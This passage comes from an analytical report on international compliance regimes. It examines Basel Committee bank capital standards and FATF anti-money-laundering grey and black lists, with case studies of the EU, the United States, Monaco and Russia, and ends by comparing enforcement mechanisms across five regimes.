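Members nearly failed to agree on who should sit on the Committee in 2026. Regional groups nominate its members, and the Eastern European group had one seat to fill. Kyrgyzstan complained at the November 2025 meeting that some countries in the group were trying to exclude five Central Asian states that had belonged to it for over 30 years. The group nominated nobody, so Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that only a regional group could nominate a candidate, although members had just accepted Kazakhstan's self-nomination for a seat on the Fund's executive committee. More than twenty countries, mostly European, backed Czechia. After arguing past midnight, members postponed the decision to a special meeting.

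By July 2026 the group had two candidates for one of the Committee's ten seats, and the Ozone Secretariat warned that members might have to vote. That would be the first time in the Protocol's 40 years that they had failed to reach consensus. Members had accepted the Committee's recommendation on North Korea without argument largely because they saw its work as technical. If rival blocs had begun to win seats in votes, a government that the Committee criticised could more easily have dismissed its findings as political.

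At the special meeting in Bangkok on 14 July, Armenia announced that the countries of the region had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan said that it had withdrawn its own candidacy for the sake of consensus, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). Members elected Azerbaijan and four other countries by acclamation. North Korea was among the states attending. The meeting lasted less than an hour.

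## Bank capital standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international rules on how much capital banks need. Unlike the members of the Montreal Protocol, who could suspend North Korea's trade under their treaty, the committee has no treaty and cannot penalise anyone. Its members, 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agree on standards and then try to get them into their own countries' rules.

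### What a bank gains from holding less capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly its shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other lenders are safe until the capital runs out.

The Committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. Rich countries' government bonds counted for nothing, home loans for half their value and company loans in full. A bank with 100 million dollars of each had 300 million in assets but 150 million in risk-weighted assets, so it needed 12 million in capital.

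Suppose two banks in different countries each lend 100 million to companies. Depositors accept 3 per cent interest and shareholders expect 10. The first bank's government requires the full 8 million of capital, so the bank must charge borrowers at least 3.56 per cent to pay its shareholders 0.8 million and its depositors 2.76 million. The second bank's government requires only 4 million, so that bank can charge as little as 3.28 per cent and take the first bank's customers. Shareholders in the second bank bear more risk and ought to demand more than 10 per cent, which would close part of the gap. But depositors who expect their government to rescue the bank will not ask for higher interest, so some of the advantage remains.

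If borrowers then fail to repay 6 million, the first bank survives with 2 million of its capital left. The second is 2 million short, and its depositors, its government and the banks that lent to it, some of which will be abroad, have to cover the loss. Other countries therefore bear part of the loss, although the second country got the jobs, taxes and cheap credit. If the first country cuts its requirement to match, neither bank wins customers and both are more likely to fail.

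The temptation to break the rules is weaker than in the fishing example, because most of the damage from a bank failure usually falls on the bank's own country. Governments therefore have their own reasons to require some capital, and are more likely to require slightly less than their neighbours do than to require none.

### From Herstatt to the 1988 accord

On 26 June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne, at the end of the German working day. Other banks had already paid it marks and were waiting for dollars in New York, where the day had just begun. Interbank lending in New York came to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. The central bank governors of ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of that year.

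At first the Basel Committee's members only divided up the work of supervising banks with offices abroad. According to its history, the committee became interested in capital in the early 1980s, when Latin American governments could not repay their loans and the big banks' capital ratios were falling. In 1983 the US Congress approved more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the indebted governments. In the same law, Congress told American regulators to raise banks' capital and to press other countries to do the same.

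The Committee discussed common measures for several years without agreeing on a minimum. In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced their own joint standard. They could apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to open or buy a business in New York or London, where every large international bank needed to operate, though they did not explicitly threaten to shut out banks from countries that did not adopt it. By December the whole Committee had published a draft, and in July 1988 it released the accord, with a deadline of the end of 1992. In September 1993 it confirmed that the ten countries' international banks met the minimum.

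Political scientists disagree about why the United States and Britain wanted the accord. Ethan Kapstein argued in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) that the debt crisis had shown regulators a shared danger. Each could make its banks safer only by making them less competitive, so they needed a common rule, and by the mid-1980s they had come to agree on how to measure capital. On this account, American and British pressure helped bring about an agreement that benefited everyone.

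Oatley and Nabors (1998) argued that the accord was meant to shift costs from one country's banks to another's. American voters saw funding for the International Monetary Fund as a rescue of reckless banks and wanted stricter rules. American banks complained that stricter rules would help foreign rivals, above all the Japanese banks, which held little capital and had captured over a third of international lending. An international minimum let Congress satisfy voters while imposing the cost on Japanese banks too. *Redistributive Cooperation* also points out that agreement came only after the United States had used its financial market power to end the arrangement that let thinly capitalised banks compete freely in New York.

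The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors on how the agreement came about, since years of talks about a shared danger had produced no minimum and the 1987 announcement produced one within a year. The terms fit their account less well, because the accord let banks count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on shares towards the minimum, and Japanese banks owned large shareholdings that had soared in value. The accord became very costly to Japan only after the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

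Later events also support Kapstein's account. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the 1988 minimum, including many that posed no competitive threat. In 2010, after American and British banks had suffered some of the worst losses of the financial crisis, the Committee raised its standards, and those banks bore much of the cost. Governments that wanted only to burden foreign rivals would have had little reason to agree.

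### What the Committee has instead of penalties

The Committee's charter commits members to implement its standards in full for their internationally active banks, but no court can enforce the charter. Members rely mainly on their power to refuse entry to each other's banks.

Under the 1975 principles known as the Concordat, the home and host countries' supervisors share responsibility for a bank's foreign offices. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a bank could exploit this. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and it ran much of its business from London, so no supervisor saw the whole group. Regulators closed it for fraud in 1991. In 1992 the Basel Committee issued minimum standards that require one home authority to supervise each international banking group as a whole. A host country that is not satisfied with that authority may refuse the bank a branch.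 Article 33 of the Chicago Convention similarly lets a country turn away aircraft whose home state certifies them below the minimum standards. The United States also requires a foreign bank to be well capitalised, with a capital ratio of at least 10 per cent, before it can carry out the full range of financial activities there.

A host country uses this power against supervisors who cannot do their job. It is much less useful against a competent supervisor whose government has weakened one part of the standard, because excluding a large French or American bank would also hurt the host's own borrowers and invite retaliation.

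Investors add some pressure, because a bank with a low ratio pays more to borrow. This helps to explain why banks in countries outside the Committee also follow its standards. But investors can compare ratios only if banks calculate them in the same way. From 1996 the Committee let banks use their own statistical models to measure the risk of their trading, and the revised accord of 2004, Basel II, extended this to loans. If a model halves a loan's risk weight, the bank can report the same ratio with half as much capital for that loan. Five days before its bankruptcy in September 2008, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated its core capital ratio at 11 per cent, far above the minimum. According to the Committee, many people lost faith in the reported ratios during the crisis, and its studies found worrying differences in how banks calculated them.

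Those differences gave governments a less visible way to favour their banks. A supervisor could keep the 8 per cent minimum while approving lenient models, and foreigners would see only a ratio that looked healthy.

### Grading the European Union and the United States

In 2012 the Committee began publishing reviews of its members' rules. A team of officials from other countries compares a member's regulations with the standard, item by item, and gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In October 2025 the Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant".

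On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published an *Assessment of Basel III regulations* for the EU and another for the United States. A Canadian supervisor led the team that reviewed the EU, and a Swiss supervisor led the team that reviewed the United States.

| Grade | EU: parts of the standard | United States: parts of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
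| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU had received the lowest overall grade of any member reviewed by then, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. Its worst mark was for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III, the stricter package that followed the crisis, added a capital charge for the risk that the other party's finances weaken and the contract loses value. EU law exempted contracts with many kinds of customer from this charge. The assessors also objected that EU banks could permanently leave government bonds out of their internal models, and that loans to small businesses needed less capital than the standard required.

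The EU replied that the Committee was about to revise the derivatives charge, so changing the law first was "difficult to justify". It added that the banks in the sample were well capitalised even after correcting for the differences. The assessors agreed that most major EU banks had far more capital than the minimum, but under their method they did not count this or any point on which EU rules were stricter than the standard.

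The EU kept the exemption in its 2024 banking law, after the Committee had finished its revision. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported that the national supervisors it had reviewed were largely assessing the risk well enough, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA publishes follow-up peer review report on CVA risk* (2025). The consultancy iason notes that the supervisors had analysed the risks from exempt contracts. The EU moved further from the standard on loans to small businesses. A 2019 law raised the maximum loan size for the full discount from 1.5 million to 2.5 million euros and created a smaller discount for the amount above that.

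The United States did more to improve its grade. On 18 November 2014, with the review nearly over, its regulators proposed changes to the rules on internal models for loans, and the assessors moved their cut-off date to the end of the month so they could take the changes into account. The assessors wrote that the grade for that part would otherwise have been lower. The regulators adopted the changes in 2015. The changes were easy to make, however, because many put into published rules what American examiners already required through unpublished instructions.

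The two low American marks were harder to fix. After the crisis, Congress had banned regulators from relying on credit ratings, which the Basel rules on securitisations (bundles of loans sold as securities) used at the time. The regulators replied that their substitute required more capital on average. On trading risk, they had kept a temporary rule past its expiry date because the Committee had not finished its own review, and they agreed to consider changes once it had. The Committee finalised its new trading rules in January 2019, but the United States had still not adopted them at the start of December 2026.

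Both governments used the Committee's unfinished work as a reason to wait, and neither hurried once it was finished. The grade probably led the United States to make its small changes when it did. It had little visible effect on the EU, where the exemptions saved European banks money and no foreign supervisor threatened to restrict the banks over them.

The reviews also cover only written rules, not how well supervisors apply them. The authorities under review supplied the calculations of how much each difference mattered. Those authorities also write the follow-up reports on what they have changed (Basel Committee, 2017). The latest follow-up reports for the EU and the United States date from March 2019.

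### The 2017 package

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III with rules that limit what banks can gain from using their own models. The main rule, the output floor, keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. If a bank's model gives 50 million and the standard method gives 100 million, the bank must use 72.5 million, and its minimum capital, at 8 per cent, rises from 4 million to 5.8 million.

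Members agreed to start in January 2022, but in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they postponed the start to January 2023, with five years to phase in the floor. Japan applied the rules to its largest banks from March 2024, ahead of its main competitors. Eurofi's *Basel III implementation* (2024), a summary of officials' discussions that February, suggests that Japan was encouraged by progress in Europe and the United States and was unwilling to reopen its own rules for fear of weakening the case for a global standard.

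| | Start of most rules | Trading rules | Main softenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 | Postponed in 2024 and again in 2025 | Keeps the derivatives exemption and small-business discount; counts some company and home loans lightly under the floor until the end of 2032 |
| Britain | January 2027 | Internal models from January 2028 | Ends the small-business discount but offsets the cost bank by bank |
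| United States | Final rules due for a vote on 10 December 2026 | Part of the same rules | Proposed a cut in large banks' overall requirements |

The Basel Committee (2026) reported that 47 per cent of members had the whole package in force by the end of September 2026. About 85 per cent had the rules on loans and the output floor in force. The trading rules were in force in the fewest members, though still in more than 40 per cent. These figures count each member equally, regardless of the size of its banks. The percentages are consistent with a total of 19 members, counting the EU as one, so 47 per cent would be nine members. The EU, Britain and the United States, home to many of the largest international banks, are not among those with the whole package in force. The Committee expects the work to be nearly complete by the middle of 2027.

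British regulators published near-final rules in 2023 and 2024, then postponed their start by a year to January 2027. They said this would allow "more time for greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. But they did not make their own rules depend on the American ones. They issued the final rules on 20 January 2026, before the United States had published its new proposals, according to Regnology's *Basel III finalization*.

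The EU postponed only its capital rules for trading, where its banks compete most directly with American ones. It did so twice, citing the need for equal conditions with other financial centres. It softened its rules for loans mainly in response to European complaints about the cost of lending to companies without credit ratings.

A model by Matschke (2021), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes this kind of waiting. A small country that puts little value on regulation loses something when it regulates, and it gains from other countries' rules only if enough of them join. It may therefore stay out because it expects others to, even though all would do better if they joined together. Britain and the EU are large and did eventually act, so the model fits their delays better than their final decisions.

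Waiting for other countries explains little of the American delay. In July 2023 US regulators proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by nearly a fifth. The banks campaigned hard against the rules, and the regulators never finished them. In March 2026, under new leadership, the regulators issued three replacement proposals, which they expect to "modestly reduce" large banks' requirements while completing Basel III (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, put the cut at about 5 per cent. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that finishing the rules would give banks more certainty (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve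 set its vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

A country can lower its banks' capital requirements without breaching the standard. The Basel Committee estimated that the final standard would itself lower large banks' minimum requirements by 1.7 per cent in the Americas, while raising them by 1.0 per cent in Europe and 3.9 per cent elsewhere. The American plan apparently cuts further, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the American one may include changes to the extra requirement for the biggest banks.

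The 1988 minimum has survived. It still applies across the membership, the Committee has added stricter requirements, and American regulators expect capital to stay well above its level before the 2008 crisis even after the cut. The 2017 package has survived only in part. Most members have adopted its central rules, but years late, and the largest have changed the parts that cost their own banks most.

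The Basel Committee plans to publish its reviews of how the EU and the United States weight risks under the new rules in the second quarter of 2029, according to its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025). That is more than six years after the agreed start date. Earlier reviews might have exposed some of the softenings sooner, but the delays were already public in the Committee's table of which members have adopted which rules. No member has lost business abroad because of an entry in that table.

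## Anti-money-laundering standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. Some proposals for international AI rules would copy it. Like the Basel Committee, FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its lists work because foreign banks react to them, so a country that is listed unfavorably can lose business abroad.

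### What a state gains from lax rules

Suppose an official steals 10 million dollars from a hospital budget and moves it to a foreign bank that does not ask where it came from. If the bank earns 1.5 per cent a year on deposits, it makes 150,000 dollars a year and its government taxes the profit, while the harm falls on patients in the official's own country. If that government makes its banks check where money comes from, the official can move the money to another country. A government that tightens its rules alone therefore gives up income and may do nothing for the patients. Most of the damage from laundering foreign money falls abroad, unlike the losses from a bank failure, so the temptation to keep lax rules is closer to that of the fishing states.

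Governments also earn money by registering companies. A shell company has no business of its own and holds money or property in its own name, which can hide the person behind it. The American state of Delaware has more registered companies than residents, and company fees and taxes fund a large part of its budget. Most of these companies are lawful, but criminals value the anonymity. Nauru, a Pacific island of some 10,000 people, went further in the 1990s and licensed about 400 banks that had no offices there. Russian central bankers estimated that 70 billion dollars left Russia through these banks in 1998.

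### Grades and lists

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations ask states to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, to have banks identify customers and report suspicious payments, and to ensure the authorities can find out who really owns a company, its "beneficial owner". FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries, including Russia, whose membership it has suspended, and nine regional bodies that extend the system to most of the world.

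Officials from other countries evaluate each state in turn. They study its laws, visit for two or three weeks and publish two sets of grades. The first covers how well the laws meet each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The second covers effectiveness, from high to low, on 11 outcomes, such as whether the courts convict launderers. FATF asks more of its members than the Basel Committee does, because the Committee's reviewers grade only written rules.

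FATF considers listing a country that gets poor grades. On effectiveness, this usually means moderate or low grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low, or low grades on at least six. The country normally gets a year to improve. If it does too little, it agrees to an action plan and FATF puts it on the grey list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring".

The black list is for countries that are not fixing serious failings. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on customers from Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

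### Why banks react

A bank in a small country usually cannot make dollar payments by itself. It keeps an account with a large bank in New York, its correspondent, which makes the payments for it. American regulators hold the correspondent responsible for checking whose money it moves, and failures are expensive. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012, partly because Mexican drug traffickers had laundered money through its American business.

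Suppose the small bank's account earns the correspondent 100,000 dollars a year and costs 60,000 to check. FATF then grey-lists the small bank's country. The correspondent's staff examine more payments and ask for more documents, and the cost rises to 130,000. To avoid a loss, the correspondent must raise its fees by at least 30,000 dollars or close the account. Closing it may be simpler, although FATF does not ask banks to do either.

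The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She expects it to work when investors trust FATF's judgement and the listed country competes for foreign capital. Unlike most trade sanctions, it does not hurt the enforcer, because a bank saves money by dropping an unprofitable customer. But nobody controls whom it harms. Migrants sending money home and charities working in the country may lose banking services along with the launderers.

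### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

In June 2000 FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories" after judging them against 25 criteria, such as whether they allowed anonymous accounts or refused to help foreign investigators. The list included the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. FATF added eight more in 2001. Members told their banks to take special care with customers from these places, and FATF could call for harsher countermeasures against those that did not reform.

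The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama changed their laws and came off the list within a year. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. The Philippines passed a law that FATF thought too weak, then strengthened it in March 2003, days before countermeasures were due. Nauru held out longer, and FATF removed it in 2005 after it had abolished its offshore banks. Myanmar, the last of the 23, came off in October 2006.

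Robert Kudrle followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking, according to Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Governments may have reformed anyway because they expected a larger effect. Some also faced direct pressure. In December 2002 the US Treasury moved to restrict Ukraine's access to American banks on the same day that FATF called for countermeasures, and Ukraine changed its law by February 2003.

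The first list covered only non-members, and small states complained of a double standard. FATF did threaten one member, Austria, which allowed anonymous savings accounts. In February 2000 it warned that it would suspend Austria in June unless the country ended these accounts, and Austria agreed.

### Monaco, 2024 to 2026

Monaco has about 39,000 people, a large private banking business and no income tax for most residents. Evaluators from MONEYVAL, one of the regional bodies, found serious weaknesses there in a December 2022 report. Monaco then passed new laws and set up a single authority to supervise firms and receive reports of suspicious payments.

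FATF acknowledged these changes but still grey-listed Monaco in June 2024, because it wanted to see the laws in use. In its action plan, FATF asked Monaco to penalise firms that broke the rules, give its investigating judges more resources, seize more suspect property, and ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets. FATF also told Monaco to improve its understanding of the risk from tax fraud committed abroad, a sensitive subject because Monaco attracts people who want to pay less tax. In 2025 the European Union put Monaco on its own high-risk list, which requires European banks to make extra checks.

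In June 2026 FATF gave Monaco's reforms a preliminary pass, subject to an on-site check, according to *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026). On 30 October it removed Monaco from its grey list, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At the same meeting it warned Vietnam about slow reform, Reuters reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

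Monaco had good reason to hurry, because its banks depend on foreigners' money. It is uncertain whether Monaco will seize as many assets now that the pressure has eased. Pakistan came off the grey list in 2015, but returned in 2018 and stayed until 2022. Mexico similarly let its aviation oversight decline after the FAA first restored its rating.

### What a listing costs

Morse found that countries listed by FATF made terrorist financing a crime, in the form FATF wanted, sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Estimates of how much money a listing drives away vary widely. Kida and Paetzold review the work of Kudrle and Morse, as well as a 2016 study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki that used records of payments between countries.

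| Study | What it measured | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received from abroad | Down 7–10% |
| Morse | Bank inflows | Down 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

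Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The main difficulty is that FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway. The paper therefore used lasso, a statistical technique that picks the most relevant controls from a long list that includes interest rates, growth and credit ratings. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank and other lending all fell after listing.

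The headline fall in inflows, 7.6 per cent of output, is smaller than it sounds because it is a share of one quarter's output. In an economy that produces 100 billion dollars a year, or 25 billion a quarter, it comes to 1.9 billion. Inflows also tended to recover after the first shock. A small rise in unrecorded flows suggests that some of the money moved to informal channels, though too little to explain the whole fall.

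The newest estimate, from Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, is much smaller. It would put the fall in the same economy at roughly 325 to 650 million dollars. Part of the difference arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes that banks had made while FATF was still evaluating the country. They also compared flows just before and just after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After delisting, countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts, and this partial recovery weakens the reward for reform.

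In the conference paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned whether markets explain FATF's influence at all. The evidence now suggests that listed countries lose some inflows, but there is weaker evidence that this loss is what makes governments comply. Ministers may instead dislike the stigma or fear being moved to the black list.

### Laws without enforcement

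In 2022 FATF reviewed ten years of evaluations and found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. As in aviation, passing a law is easier than enforcing it. With money laundering, a government may also gain by not enforcing the law, since it can show evaluators a statute and keep the deposits that enforcement would drive away.

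Some governments use the pressure of a grey-listing for other ends. Savage (2026), in *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic*, argues that a listing too often leads governments to suppress civil society instead of making real reforms. FATF's standards cover charities because terrorists can misuse charities. A ministry can more easily restrict a charity that criticizes the government than prosecute a well-connected banker.

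Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, criticised the whole system in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He estimated that it affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both figures depend on rough estimates, since nobody can count criminal income, and recovered money leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. Pol's criticism of the grades is harder to answer. He argues that FATF's "outcomes" mostly count activity, such as investigations and inspections, so a country can score well without having less crime.

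FATF's current round of evaluations puts more weight on effectiveness and will take about six years, compared with more than ten for the last round. Countries now receive a roadmap of key actions with a deadline, as FATF explained after its June 2026 meeting. A roadmap can require a government to use its laws, which addresses the gap in the 2022 review. Pol's complaint still applies, because evaluators continue to grade what the authorities do and have no reliable measure of how much money is laundered.

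### Russia

On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership and excluded it from meetings, saying the war was contrary to FATF's principles. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, citing its arms trade with Iran and North Korea. The October 2026 black list still includes only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

FATF's lists are meant to reflect a country's controls, and Russia received fairly good grades in 2019, so there is a technical case for leaving it off. But FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China, India and Saudi Arabia, which have kept up trade with Russia. Western banks had already cut most ties because of sanctions, so a blacklisting would mainly have affected banks in countries whose governments did not want it. In 2000 Russia wanted access to Western banks and an equal seat at FATF,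 and the blacklist led it to change its law, but by 2023 FATF had little left to withhold.

### American company owners

The United States passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which removed about 99 per cent of the businesses covered, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Treasury made the change permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies must still report owners who are not American (Fitzgerald 2026, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*).

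FATF's grades for ownership transparency changed as follows.

| Year | Grade for the law | Grade for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | Not reassessed |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) gave the effectiveness grade, and its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) gave the upgrade. FATF raised the American grade just after the register opened, and a year later the Treasury exempted most companies from it. Police had made limited use of the register even before the exemption. GAO found that searches by the six federal agencies with access fell sharply in October 2024, five months earlier.

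FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Its inspectors had visited in March, before the August rule. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and had satisfactory laws on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The two low grades were for company ownership and for the supervision of businesses outside finance, including lawyers, accountants and estate agents, who have no comprehensive anti-laundering duties. The inspectors estimated that the remaining ownership rules cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original rules were meant to cover 32 million companies. FATF put the United States in "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reports to other members, but did not grey-list it.

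The United States had two low grades, far fewer than usually lead to grey-listing, so FATF made no obvious exception by leaving it off the list. But FATF's count gives company ownership the same weight in every country, even though an anonymous company in Delaware is useful to criminals all over the world, unlike one in a poor country with few foreign investors.

Even a grey-listing might do the United States little harm. The banks that enforce the lists clear their dollar payments in New York, and they could not cut ties there without losing much of their business. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. So the penalty depends on how much a country needs foreign banks, and hardly at all on how much its lax rules harm others.

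FATF has tried to correct part of this imbalance. In October 2024 it decided to prioritize listing its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial systems, and to list the poorest countries only if they pose a significant risk. Members can be listed, as Türkiye was in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But the June 2026 grey list, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), has 22 places on it, none of them FATF members.

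Under its roadmap, the United States has three years to make ownership information on American companies available to federal authorities and to end the exemption for American owners. According to Pycraft, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies before it exempted them. It has asked the National Archives for permission to destroy the reports, citing privacy and security.

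## What the cases share and where they differ

In four of the five regimes, at least one large state has broken an important rule and kept what it gained. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to an exception. Factories in China broke the ban on CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities acted against them even though other members had imposed no penalty.

| Regime | Who gained by cheating | How others found out | Who punished it | What punishing cost | Large state that kept its gain |
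|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and orbits | Armed forces that jam; governments that claim orbits they do not use | Victims notice at once; deadlines expose unused claims | ITU officials cancel unused claims; nobody punishes jamming | Almost nothing | Russia (jamming) |
| Aviation safety | Governments that save on inspectors | ICAO audits, spot checks, accidents | The FAA and the EU | Little, since rival airlines gain passengers | Russia (leased aircraft) |
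| Ozone | Makers and users of cheap CFCs | Members' own reports, air samples | All members together | Little, since makers of substitutes gain | None clearly |
| Bank capital | Thinly capitalised banks and their governments | Published ratios, reviews of written rules | Host supervisors and investors | A lot, if the bank is large | The EU (exemptions) |
| Money laundering | Financial centres and company registries | Visits by foreign evaluators | Foreign banks, after a FATF listing | Nothing, since banks drop unprofitable customers | The United States (company owners) |

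In every case except banking, those who punished a breach lost little by it, and some of their firms profited. That probably explains why they carried out their threats. In banking, no supervisor has shut out a large bank over a poor Basel grade.

### Where each mechanism mattered

| Mechanism | Radio | Aviation | Ozone | Bank capital | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access condition | Missing | Worked on Mexico | Worked on exporters | Worked in 1987, mostly idle since | Worked on small centres |
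| Mutual recognition | Missing | Worked | Missing | Worked against weak supervisors only | Missing |
| Verification | Worked between neighbours | Guided the penalties | Worked on CFC-11 | Mostly idle | Guided the penalties |
| Side payments | Missing | Technical help only | Worked on China and India | Missing | Missing |

Market access conditions changed a government's conduct when its industry depended on foreign business, as Mexico's airlines and Monaco's banks did. An FAA rating led Mexico's government to ask its Congress for a new law, but the same rating had no visible effect on Russia, whose airlines could rely on domestic routes. China and India, which had huge home markets, held out against the Protocol's trade ban until members offered money. The size of the target country's home market therefore predicts the result better than the wording of the condition does.

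Large markets can still restrain each other. The European Union's planned retaliation ended the American steel tariffs, and its aviation regulator made Boeing wait for a separate European review of the 737 MAX. Both times the EU could restrict access to a market that American firms badly wanted.

Mutual recognition gives governments a daily benefit that they could lose by breaking the rules. An airline that flies abroad on its home country's certificates would notice within hours if other countries stopped accepting them. In banking, a host country can refuse a whole bank but cannot reject a single weak rule in the bank's home regulations. Recognition also spreads mistakes, as it did when other countries accepted the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. In the other three regimes, members do not recognise each other's supervision.

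In these cases, exposing a breach was often not enough to end it. Russia's jamming continued after its neighbours had traced it, because no serious penalty followed. Exposure alone was enough when the breach was worth little to the government concerned. Officials who had neglected to send ozone data supplied it once they had a meeting to attend, and the Chinese state had little to gain from illegal foam factories that embarrassed it abroad. In aviation and money-laundering control, audits mattered because the FAA, the EU and foreign banks acted on the results, whereas nobody acts on Basel grades.

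Only the ozone regime paid states on a large scale to join. The ITU's plan of reserved orbital positions resembles a payment in kind, though the donors gave up little. Donors can tire of making side payments, as the Fund's 2026 budget suggests.

### Other reasons the regimes may have lasted

Perhaps members complied because the rules required little of them, as Downs and colleagues would suspect. Much of the record fits that explanation. In aviation and money laundering, many governments have passed the required laws but neglected the harder work of enforcing them. Members of the Basel Committee have followed the 1988 capital minimum far more faithfully than the 2017 package. But some members gave up something valuable. Nauru abolished its offshore banks, Austria ended anonymous savings accounts, and the rich countries closed a whole branch of their chemical industry.

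A more specific objection to the ozone case is that substitutes for CFCs were ready before the treaty. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tests this by counting how often American patents and journal articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. It compares them with hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

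Before 1987 there were few patents on the 14 molecules and no upward trend. After the Protocol, patents rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which compares the 14 molecules with a weighted mix of other molecules, gives much smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that the rise was statistically clear only from 1989. If firms had made the discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they should have filed a burst of patents right after signing. Consumer pressure also doesn't seem to explain the rise, because patents on molecules with no use in consumer appliances rose about as much.

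The paper also explains why people could see the transition as both easy and hard. Some early cuts needed only recycling, more careful use or a known chemical, and in 1988 American regulators approved one existing substitute for fast-food packaging. Refrigeration and air conditioning were much harder. Chemists had known of the likely replacements for decades, but they did not know enough about their toxicity or how they would behave in a compressor.

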